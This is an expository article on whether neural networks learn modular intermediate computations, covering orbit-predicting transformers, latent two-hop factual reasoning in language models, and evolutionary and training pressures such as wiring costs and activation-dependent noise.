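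The duplicate adders are different. Deleting the weights for one sum left the other almost intact, and no change of axes can turn two independent adders into one. Csordás and colleagues found too much separation between the adders, and looking along new directions can only reveal more separation.

The fractured skull falls between these cases. A search like that of Saha and colleagues might find more order in the gradient-trained skull than Kumar and colleagues did. Kumar and colleagues varied the weights along random directions, but a module might lie along a few directions that a random choice would almost never hit. They also considered only rotations, whereas the motion and colour networks separated only under the linear definition.

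Finding that order wouldn't show that the network avoids duplication, though. Suppose one neuron draws the left eye and another draws the right eye, using separate weights. Adding their activations gives a symmetric pair of eyes, so a linear map would recover a symmetric feature. The network would still have learned each eye separately, and changing the weights for one wouldn't change the other.

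Double dissociation also tests for separate functions, not for intermediate steps in a computation. Saha and colleagues tried to use it to separate two tasks, comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best score was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. If a network uses one comparison step for both tasks, deleting that step harms both, so the score should be close to zero. A network with thoroughly entangled computations would give the same result, so the test can't identify an intermediate computation that several tasks share, which is the kind of module the counting argument most supports.

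### Predicting orbits without forces

Sometimes researchers know which intermediate quantity generated the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. The simulator used Newton's laws, in which two bodies' masses and the distance between them determine a force, and the force determines how their motion changes. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

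Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like force. They trained it further on a few examples of a new task and checked how well it predicted the rest, without examining its activations. A network that already computes the Newtonian quantities should need only a few examples to learn to output forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, this network predicted the others poorly.

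They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. Some depended on only one mass and ignored distance. For a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

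*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) offers an explanation for this failure, which it describes as gravitational force failing to emerge in the transformer's internal representations. The experiment doesn't establish that force is missing from those representations, because it tested only how the network behaved after further training. A network might compute a quantity for one purpose and fail to use it for another.

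The comparison with the better-informed model is also uneven because that model received the planet's mass directly. In Newton's formula, the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the path of a light planet hardly depends on its mass, so the orbits contain little information about it. This could explain some of the odd formulas. It is a less convincing explanation for the poor results on our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the network only had to learn how the force changes along the orbit.

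The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed an ellipse. A network could work out the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it without computing force, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. That solution would be direct with respect to force, but it would still have intermediate steps.

Results from the board game Othello suggest how this can happen. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predict legal ones. Vafa and colleagues gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained them on a small sample, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. A perfect score is 1. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of one with no Othello training. Othello training improved Mamba's score from 0.30 to 0.68 but made the model worse at telling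 different boards apart.

The networks tended to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right. The original training had rewarded it only for predicting the next move, so it could ignore any piece that didn't affect which moves were legal.

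## Do language models work out the middle fact or store the answer?

In the orbit experiment, the network could have used intermediate quantities that nobody thought to test for. Questions that chain facts together are easier to study because the intermediate result is obvious. To name the mother of a song's singer, a model can retrieve the singer and then look up the singer's mother, which is the modular solution, or it can store the mother's name with the song, which is the direct solution. Researchers call this kind of question a *two-hop question* and the unstated singer the *bridge entity*.

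Both solutions work for questions that appeared in training, but only the modular one should work for new combinations of facts. Suppose a model has learned who sings the song and, separately, who that singer's mother is, but the song and the mother never appeared together in its training data. The direct solution should fail here because the model has no stored answer linking the song to the mother.

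Models that write out their reasoning avoid the problem, because once they have written the singer's name, they only have to answer a single-fact question. To study what happens inside the network, researchers ask for an immediate answer, so any reasoning has to be *latent*, meaning it takes place in the network's activations.

### Right answers without the middle fact

A correct answer to a question about the real world is weak evidence of latent reasoning. Many web pages that mention the song "Imagine" also mention Yoko Ono, so a model could name the singer's wife without retrieving John Lennon. It could also guess a year, city or name that is a common answer to that type of question. And some descriptions are so familiar that they work like names, so asking for the birthday of "the 17th US president" is closer to asking a single-fact question about Andrew Johnson.

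Inventing the facts is the surest way to rule out stored answers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on facts about fictional people, so no earlier text could have contained the answers. To detect guessing, they also checked whether a model gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer picked at random from another question.

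The alternative to inventing facts is to filter real ones. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. They dropped any chain in which two non-neighbouring items were directly linked in the database, or one item's name gave away a later item. They also asked each model about every fact separately and kept only the chains whose facts it could all recall. Filtering is weaker than inventing facts, because two items can appear together on many web pages without being linked in Wikidata.

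Invented facts have the opposite weakness. A model learns them late and from artificial text, so it may fail to chain them for reasons that don't apply to ordinary knowledge. Balesni and colleagues warn about both weaknesses.

### What small transformers learned

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* avoided the uncertainty about training data by training small transformers from scratch. The researchers created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, or 40,000 in total. They trained the model on all of these facts individually, and on chained questions built from only 95% of them.

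In one run, the training data had 7.2 chained questions for every fact. The model fitted them after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on unseen chains had not exceeded 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, that accuracy approached 100%, another case of grokking. The improvement was limited to chains of facts that had appeared in other chains. On chains built from the remaining 5% of facts, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

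The speed of this change depended on the ratio of chained questions to single facts. With 18 chained questions per fact, the model got 96.7% of unseen chains right before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not have this effect. This fits the comparison of storage needs, in which chaining saves more space when there are more chained questions for each fact.

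To find out how the trained model worked, the researchers used interchange interventions, which replace some of the model's activations with those from a slightly different question. They also used the *logit lens*, which decodes a middle layer's activations as if they came from the final layer. In the fully trained model, the first five of eight layers retrieved the bridge entity. The later layers combined it with the second relation, such as "mother of", and retrieved the answer.

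Before the model generalised, the logit lens could already read the bridge entity in the fifth layer, but changing the activations there had little effect on the answer. The model was computing the bridge entity while still relying mostly on stored answers. This happens because a transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so after "song, singer" it is in the same state whether or not "mother" follows. If nothing follows, the correct output is the singer. Training on single facts therefore also teaches the model the first half of the modular solution, and a probe would find the bridge entity in a model that doesn't yet use it.

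The second half is harder to learn because the model can't return to its early layers, so its later layers need their own copy of any fact that comes second in a chain. Training encourages the model to make that copy only if the fact has come second in a training chain, and the 5% of facts left out of the chains never did.

The researchers trained separate transformers to compare an attribute of two entities, and these did generalise to facts that had appeared only on their own in training. Comparison also needs two lookups, but neither depends on the other's result, so both can use the same layers.

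### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using a test that separates the two hops. The table shows how well their models did on unseen chains, depending on whether each fact had appeared in other chains during training or only by itself.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Transformer with shared layers |
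|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in chains | Seen in chains | Near 100% | 100% |
| Seen only by itself | Seen in chains | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Seen in chains | Seen only by itself | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only by itself | Seen only by itself | Near chance | 84% |

The standard transformer's failures all involve the second hop. To check the first hop, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations representing the bridge entity with activations for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, but later it usually didn't. The model had learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it, which is what a reusable intermediate result requires. The swaps began to succeed at about the same time as accuracy on unseen chains rose.

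They attribute the second-hop failure to the fact that learning single facts doesn't train the later layers to take an entity and a relation and look up something new. On a single-fact question, the early layers have already found the answer, so the later layers only have to pass it on to the output. Consistent with this, a simple linear map could almost reproduce what the later layers did on single-fact questions, but it did worse on two-hop questions.

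In a stronger test, Zhang and colleagues trained the later layers further on the facts that had appeared only by themselves, presenting the entity and the relation as activations instead of words. Accuracy on the failing chains improved substantially, even though they added no chained questions. So the later layers could do the second lookup once they had learned the facts from activations.

The last column of the table shows another remedy, a looped transformer. Its first four layers and last four had the same weights, so the layers that retrieved the singer could run again to retrieve the mother. This removes the need for a second copy, but only if the first pass produces the bridge entity in a form that the same layers can use as input. Zhang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity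 between the bridge entity in the fifth layer and the same entity read as a word in the first was 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly 0 in the standard one.

Looped models could also chain facts written in natural language. On chains where both facts had appeared only by themselves, the network design in the table got 66% right, compared with 84% on the artificial facts. A second design got 62% right on the natural-language facts and 54% on the artificial ones.

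He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained models with shared layers for about a million steps. The models learned to answer chains of facts that had appeared in training only by themselves, and the logit lens showed them retrieving the bridge entity. When the researchers added training questions that used those facts in both positions, the models reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. When the added questions used those facts only as second hops, the models also learned to answer unseen chains, but the logit lens did not reveal the correct bridge entity in the middle layers.

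He and colleagues call these models "fake grokked". The logit lens could have missed a bridge entity represented in an unusual form, but a second experiment also suggests that the difference is real. The researchers taught each model 2,000 new facts. Models that had previously retrieved the bridge entity could immediately use a new fact as the first hop of a chain, while the fake-grokked models memorised the facts but couldn't chain them. Success on unseen combinations is therefore good evidence against a stored answer, but it doesn't prove that the model used the expected middle step.

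Even the better models failed when the new fact came second, although they found the right bridge entity. Sharing layers evidently doesn't make every newly learned fact available for the second lookup.

### Teaching new facts to large models

Balesni and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models have the same limitation, partly because a model that has to write down its reasoning is easier to monitor. They *fine-tuned* four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which means they trained them further on a smaller dataset. This dataset contained new facts about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing.

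There were 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer as practice, both with and without written steps. On the other 243, the models could recall the single facts and did well on two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure answer probabilities, the right city was no more probable than a random city from the test set.

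The failure doesn't seem to come from storing the facts in the wrong order, with the birthplace in an earlier layer than the marriage. If facts were spread evenly across the layers and nothing else was wrong, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the marriages into layers 0 to 12 and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy still didn't improve. Rewarding activations that resembled the bridge entity didn't help either, because the models learned to produce those activations for the practice questions but not for new ones.

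Zhang and colleagues' account can explain why the right order wasn't enough. The later layers had learned Hay's birthplace from text containing the name "Hay", but in the two-hop question they received only the activations the first lookup produced. Balesni and colleagues had suggested a similar mismatch, in which a representation that works for outputting a name doesn't work as the input to another lookup.

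The models did better when only one of the facts was invented. In 17 further datasets, Llama 3 8B learned facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language. The researchers then asked, for example, who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. Its training text could not have linked a fictional person to the creator of a real language, so these correct answers are strong evidence of latent two-hop reasoning.

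Balesni and colleagues left open why models can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. The experiments on small transformers suggest that the order may explain it. The invented fact always came first and the real one second, and a large model has probably used well-known facts as second hops many times during training. If that is right, reversing the order should make the task much harder, as He and colleagues found.

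The models also did better than chance at combining two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence that they work out the middle fact, because the document links the first person to the final answer. After reading that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, a model can learn to associate Russ directly with Showing.

Models trained from scratch, like fine-tuned ones, can fail to chain separate facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. Some of these people also appeared in chained statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend, while the rest appeared only in biographies. The models got 1–2% of two-hop questions right for people who appeared only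 in biographies, under every training mixture, even where they recalled 97% of the single facts. For people who also appeared in chained statements, models trained on the best mixture got 76% right.

That 76% may include stored answers. The chained statements described the same people as the test questions, so a model might have read some of the answers during training. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. But the failure on the second group doesn't settle this, because a model that does chain facts would also fail there if its later layers held only the facts that had appeared as second hops.

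Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the chained statements. It stayed at 2% when the statements named the friend, but rose to 54% when they omitted the name, and to 71% when the researchers also wrote them in a compact database format. If a statement names the friend, a model can predict the birthday from that name without having to work out who the friend is.

### How many hops can current models manage?

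Large models now do much better on facts they learned in ordinary training. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of a new set of two-hop questions and 34% of a set of three-hop questions without writing out any steps. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models tested were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Many of these questions used a number as the bridge entity, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Few texts would mention the two together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini's results are still somewhat uncertain because users couldn't completely switch off its written reasoning. The tester discarded responses that contained any, but some hidden steps might have gone undetected.

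Gemini's higher scores also depended on adding filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without it, the model got 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions right. The filler doesn't add layers, so it can't increase the number of steps the model can carry out in sequence. It may help by giving the model more places to carry out lookups in parallel.

Detkov and colleagues found a similar pattern in October 2026 in three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron). From memory, the models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they could recall every fact involved. This drop is steeper than a constant failure rate would produce. If each additional hop succeeded 64% of the time, four-hop accuracy would be 0.64³, or 26%.

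A limit on the number of layers could explain the steeper drop, since each lookup has to come after the previous one. Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of hops. They also found that the training data needed grows exponentially, much as in the lower bound for chains of lookups.

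The models that Detkov and colleagues tested did far better when the prompt contained the facts. The researchers replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 irrelevant chains. All three models got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Kimi got 81% of four-hop questions right, but only 29% of six-hop questions. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can search it for the bridge entity, so its later layers don't need a stored copy of the second fact.

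Having the information in the prompt doesn't always help this much. When the prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points, the models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. Finding a point two steps away requires more than following a single chain, because it also involves choosing among several branches and excluding closer points.

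Smaller models struggle to follow even a simple chain of facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt gave the birth years of three people, matched each of three other people to one of them born in the same year, and asked when someone in the second group was born. Most models' accuracy was within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, even though they could retrieve a directly stated year at least 99% of the time.

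The 8-billion-parameter transformers were a partial exception, scoring about 50%. A model could reach that score by ruling out one of the three years and guessing between the other two. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. These were *base models*, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots, and they had been trained on much less text than leading models. The results show that latent two-hop reasoning develops late in ordinary training, but they don't establish a limit for larger models.

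OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle longer chains. Each question in one set leads from a city to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number. The harder versions describe the city in one or more extra steps instead of naming it. The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, over 20 to 50 attempts at each version.

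| How the question identifies the city | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital city along the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Repeated attempts at one question are much weaker evidence than the same number of different questions. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a lucky guess could explain some of the low scores. But Astra matched or beat Sol on all 24 questions in the test. Another question led from a country's flag to its national drink, the grain used to make it, and a physicist with a similar first name. Astra answered it correctly every time, and Sol did so 5% of the time.

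Astra is a looped transformer, so its success fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that reusing layers makes the second lookup easier. Astra may also have succeeded because it is a more capable model in general, which is the explanation OpenAI prefers. Testing the effect of looping would require comparing two large models that differ only in looping.

### A middle step and a shortcut together

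A model can also use both solutions on the same question. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, and the bridge entity is Texas.

Individual neurons in a large model usually respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model whose units, called *features*, are easier to interpret, and traced how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make the answer "Austin" more likely. The researchers also found a direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin" that bypassed the Texas features.

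They then tested the two-step path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. In the most direct test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

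The swap is good evidence of an intermediate computation, because the same second step worked with a different state. But it doesn't measure how much of the support for "Austin" normally comes through Texas. The researchers imposed the new state strongly enough to change the answer, and that could work even if the shortcut usually contributes a large share of the support. Some swaps with places other than US states had to be imposed more strongly.

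It is also hard to tell how common this combination is. Lindsey and colleagues estimate their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a shortcut is more likely here than for an obscure pair of facts.

Another result from Detkov and colleagues might also reflect a mixture of the two solutions. On six-hop questions, the models scored 4–29% when the prompt gave the facts under invented names, and 2–6% from memory. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, accuracy rose to 36–71%. The lowest of these scores is higher than the best prompt-only and memory-only scores added together. With real names, a model could follow the prompt for some steps and use stored associations to skip others. It could also use stored associations to rule out wrong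 answers, which would raise the score without any chaining.

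## What makes a network more likely to form modules?

How likely a network is to learn a modular solution depends partly on choices people make. For example, transformers with shared layers learned to chain facts that standard transformers could not. Some choices make a module possible. A modular solution to the equality task, for instance, needs at least two hidden layers. Other choices make a module easier to learn than the direct solutions that are still available. A few rule out every solution without a module.

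### Goals that change but share parts

Biologists have studied this question for longer than AI researchers have, because living things have many modules while simulated evolution usually produces networks without them. These simulations randomly change copies of a population of networks, keep the networks that score best, and repeat for many generations.

In 2005, the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits with four inputs, w, x, y and z, and switched the goal every 20 generations. Both goals depended on whether x differed from y and whether z differed from w. One required the output to be TRUE only when both pairs differed, and the other when at least one did. Biologists call such goals *modularly varying*, because they combine the same smaller questions in different ways. When the goals alternated, the circuits evolved parts that matched the smaller questions,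 and they adapted quickly after each switch. They did not become modular when the goal stayed fixed.

The toy equality task shows how this could work. Suppose the goal alternates between "both pairs match" and "at least one pair matches". A modular network computes p and q, which are 1 when their pairs match and 0 otherwise. It can use the score p + q − 1½ for the first goal and p + q − ½ for the second, so it only has to change one constant. A direct network could use the score ½ − |u| − |v| for the first goal, but for the second it would have to add ½|u + v| + ½|u − v|, which means changing four weights. Random mutations will usually produce the one change sooner than the four.

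But some direct networks are just as quick to adjust. The quantity

f = 3|u| + 3|v| − |u + v| − |u − v|

is 0 if both pairs match, between 1 and 3 if one does, and at least 4 if neither does. The scores ½ − f and 3½ − f therefore meet the two goals, and again only a constant changes, although the network never works out whether a = b. Alternating goals favour networks that are easy to adjust, and those need not be modular. A third goal, such as "the first pair matches", would defeat this network because f treats the two pairs alike.

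Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) studied changing goals in a model simple enough to solve exactly, in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. An example with two weights illustrates one way such goals can favor modularity. Suppose a network outputs ax₁ + bx₂ and the right answer is always x₁. While the two inputs are always equal, any a and b that add up to 1 will work. If the environment changes so that x₂ = −x₁, a − b must be 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 works in both environments, and that solution ignores x₂, as a modular one should. A fixed training set with both kinds of example would have the same effect, so in this case the benefit comes from the variety of examples rather than from switching between environments.

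The evidence that changing goals make networks more modular is mixed. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating targets did not make simulated gene networks more modular under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed. A group of AI safety researchers who tried to repeat the 2005 result tentatively concluded that it did not replicate.

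Modules can also evolve without changing goals. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that they arise when one set of genes has to produce new patterns of activity while keeping the old ones. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that selecting for a second pattern made gene networks more modular, and that the increase was larger in networks with fewer connections. Having to produce several patterns is closer to AI training than changing goals are, because AI systems usually learn many tasks at once. It also fits the earlier calculation, in which extra output heads favoured a shared step.

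### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a pressure toward modularity that works under a fixed goal. Wiring in a brain takes material and energy and slows signals down. They evolved networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image, four pixels on the left and four on the right, contained an object, meaning one of a set of chosen patterns. In half of the runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In the other half, it also favoured networks with less wiring, though this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

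Each version ran 50 times for 25,000 generations. The modularity score in the table compares the number of connections inside groups of neurons with the number expected in a random network. The last two rows come from a separate test, in which perfectly accurate networks had to adapt to a new goal.

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
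| Runs with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron answering for each side | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The wiring cost also made the task easier to solve. To collect 50 perfect networks for the "both sides" goal, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it. They suggest this is because networks with fewer connections have fewer numbers to get right.

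A separate search found perfect networks at nearly every combination of modularity and wiring cost. Accuracy alone therefore did not produce modules, because a population could reach a non-modular solution and stay there. Low wiring cost went with high modularity only among the perfect networks with the lowest costs. Penalizing wiring cost thus favored modules but did not require them, and many runs still ended without them.

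Clune and colleagues ruled out other explanations for why the wiring cost made networks more modular. Replacing the cost with a random number did not have this effect, and neither did making mutations ten times as likely to delete a connection as to add one. Basing the cost on the number of connections worked about as well as basing it on their length. Combining the cost with alternating goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

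The modularity score is weak evidence of an intermediate computation, though, because the cost also raised it on a task that can't be split into left and right halves (reporting whether any four pixels were on). Single neurons that computed the answer for one side are better evidence, since a modular solution needs exactly that intermediate result. They appeared in 39% of runs, while 56% of runs had separated inputs.

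It is less clear that a wiring cost has the same effect under gradient descent. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which penalising long connections made a trained network more modular, but the result did not hold with other learning algorithms. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* describes two more recent attempts to get modules by penalising connections during training. Both succeeded only after the researchers added another regularisation or optimisation technique.

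### When modules work better but do not evolve

Selection for performance favors modular networks only when they perform better, which may depend on network size. Tosh and McNally (2015), in *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, compared networks whose wiring was fixed in advance. With 25 neurons, the modular network did worse than one of two non-modular designs. With 145 neurons, it usually did at least as well as both.

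In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, Tosh (2016) then let the wiring of the larger network evolve. After 10,000 generations, the networks were no more modular than randomly rewired ones, and they performed worse than networks of the same size with fixed wiring. Tosh concluded that a good modular solution exists, but that small changes lead to inferior solutions where evolution gets stuck.

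The mutations may partly explain why modules didn't form. In each generation, every connection had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching on or off, so about five switched in each network. The evolved networks had 2,306 of the 4,608 possible connections on average, close to the 2,304 expected if a coin toss had decided each one. The amount of wiring therefore looks like the result of random switching rather than selection. Tosh tried many other settings, including one that avoids this problem because deleted connections could never return, but modules didn't form in that version either.

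The task also had no intermediate step for evolution to find. A network had to respond to 100 arbitrary inputs out of 256. Each input came as 12 blocks of eight bits, and any single block was enough to identify it. In a modular network for this task, 12 modules each read one block and the last neuron combines their outputs, but no module depends on another's result.

Larger jumps did produce modular networks. Tosh started with one small network, duplicated all of it, including its weights, let it evolve further, and repeated this until there were 16 copies. Performance dropped after each duplication, then recovered and usually ended up higher than before. But each new copy also received its own stream of inputs, so the larger networks had more information as well as more modules.

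### Sparse wiring is not always modular

The mutation experiments of Friedlander and colleagues separate two effects that a wiring cost combines. Whatever the task, multiplicative mutations made the matrices A and B *sparse*, meaning that many entries were close to zero. For example, when every output depended on every input, a pair of 3-by-3 matrices ended up with six of their 18 entries near zero, the most that a perfect solution allows. Those zeros did not divide the network into modules, which appeared only when the task consisted of separate parts.

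Selection also had to be fairly lenient. Populations often got stuck at a mediocre solution, and escaping it usually involved becoming less modular for a while. Friedlander and colleagues found that under very strict selection, the matrices could not effectively escape non-modular solutions.

Ordinary gradient descent adds a small amount to each weight, so a weight near zero can change as quickly as any other. An engineer could make the changes multiplicative by writing each weight as w = v² and training v instead. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to w and η is the step size, one step changes w by about −4ηgw. This change is proportional to w, so weights near zero tend to stay there, as they did in the evolutionary model.

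Sparsity alone does not always produce modules in gradient-trained networks either. Qian and colleagues trained a small linear network to output its four inputs unchanged while penalising the absolute size of its weights, a common way to push weights to zero. The network became sparse but not modular. In a deeper network, the same penalty removed so many connections that their measure of modularity became unstable.

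### Noise that grows with the signal

Qian and colleagues had more success with noise. On their task of four unrelated functions, noise of the same size in every neuron left the inputs mixed. When the noise grew with a neuron's activation, as it does in real neurons, each input got its own channel.

In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an average error of

σ² × Σ w²|h|^α,

where h is a neuron's activation, w is one of its outgoing weights, σ sets the strength of the noise, and the sum runs over all the outgoing weights. With α = 0 the noise is the same size everywhere, and the extra error depends only on the squared weights. This is the same penalty as weight decay, and it doesn't discourage mixing. With α = 1 or 2 the noise is larger in more active neurons.

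A small example shows why this favours separate channels. Suppose two inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, must pass through two ReLU units and come out unchanged. To avoid losing negative values, each unit must add a constant to keep its sum at zero or above. If each unit carries one input, the constant is 1 and the average squared activation is 1⅓. If the units carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the sums have a wider range, so the constant must be √2 and the average squared activation rises to 2⅓. The squared weights between the neurons add up to the same total in both cases. The noise therefore adds 75% more error to the mixed network than to the separate one when α = 2, but the same error to both when α = 0.

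A linear network doesn't need the constants, and the difference disappears. Consistent with this, Qian and colleagues found that a linear network trained with α = 2 stayed mixed. Activation functions that level off, such as tanh, also weakened the effect.

Strong noise makes a network less accurate, so the researchers turned the formula into a loss penalty that requires no noise. The penalty produced modular connections in deep ReLU networks. Dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, also produced modular connections.

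One experiment came closer to testing an intermediate computation. The network first had to mix two of its four inputs, then apply a separate function to each of the four resulting numbers. With the penalty, it did all the mixing in its first layer and kept the four channels separate after that. When the task instead required mixing at the end, the network did it in its last layer.

Qian and colleagues grouped individual neurons by their incoming weights, so they would have missed modules that lie along other directions, like those that Saha and colleagues found. Networks trained with weight decay may therefore still have modules. The penalty may partly work by lining up existing modules with neurons, which would still help an engineer who wants to find or change them.

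The penalty also requires a lot of data. To learn that an output doesn't depend on a particular input, a network needs examples that lie close enough together to compare. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed to learn a function of one input. If m is 10, four inputs need about 40,000 examples and eight need about 800 million. In their experiments, the number of examples needed also grew exponentially with the number of inputs. A learner that knew from the start that the functions were separate could learn them from about m examples, because every example would teach it something about all of them.

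### Building the parts in

A designer who knows how a task divides up can build the division into the network. In the toy equality task, there are 2²⁵⁶ ways to assign TRUE or FALSE to the 256 inputs, and a learner that rules none out in advance needs all 256 answers. Suppose instead that one part of the network receives only a and b, another receives only c and d, and each passes on a single bit. Each part has 2¹⁶ possible rules, and there are 16 ways to combine the two bits, so at most 2³⁶ possibilities remain. Since a TRUE-or-FALSE answer provides at most one bit of information, the theoretical minimum falls from 256 examples to 36 or fewer. If both parts must also use the same weights, the minimum falls to 20 or fewer.

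Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, derived a similar reduction in the number of training examples needed for tasks with continuous inputs. In their model, the right answer is a sum of functions, each of which depends on only b numbers computed from an m-dimensional input. An ordinary network needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with m. If the network is instead a sum of separate parts that each receive b numbers, the number grows exponentially with b and doesn't depend on m.

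This result assumes that the network's output is a linear function of its weights, which is only an approximation. It also holds the total number of weights fixed, but a network needs more weights to select its b numbers from a larger input.

A wrong division can rule out every good solution. If the designer of the equality network pairs a with c and b with d, and each part still passes on one bit, the network can get at most 168 of the 256 inputs right. It does this by answering FALSE when a and b are both 1 and TRUE otherwise, which gets only eight more inputs right than always answering TRUE. If each part could pass on 16 different codes, it could describe its inputs completely, and the later layers could still find the answer. Loosening the constraint in this way reduces the harm from a wrong division, but it also reduces the amount of data that a correct division saves.

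### Parts that do not become modules

Even when a network is divided into the right parts, training may not lead each part to learn the right function. Boopathy and colleagues tested this on sums of sine waves, where each wave varied along its own direction in the input. A network with the correct separate parts but random starting weights did worse than an ordinary network, although in theory it should have needed far less data.

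They then chose each part's starting weights more carefully, by searching for an input direction along which that part could fit the answers with small weights. The answers look irregular along a wrong direction, so fitting them should take larger weights. Ordinary training from these starting weights produced parts that matched the true ones, and the network beat both alternatives. It also did better at naming the objects in several photographs presented together.

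On a harder version of the task, where the five parts depended on distances instead of directions, the separate parts helped even with random starting weights.

| Network | Error on new examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.30 |
| Separate parts, random start | 0.56 |
| Separate parts, chosen start | 0.39 |

Even with the careful start, the amount of data needed still grew with the number of dimensions, so the saving was smaller than the theory predicted. Boopathy and colleagues also adapted the search to the known form of each task, so a designer who knows less about the task might gain less.

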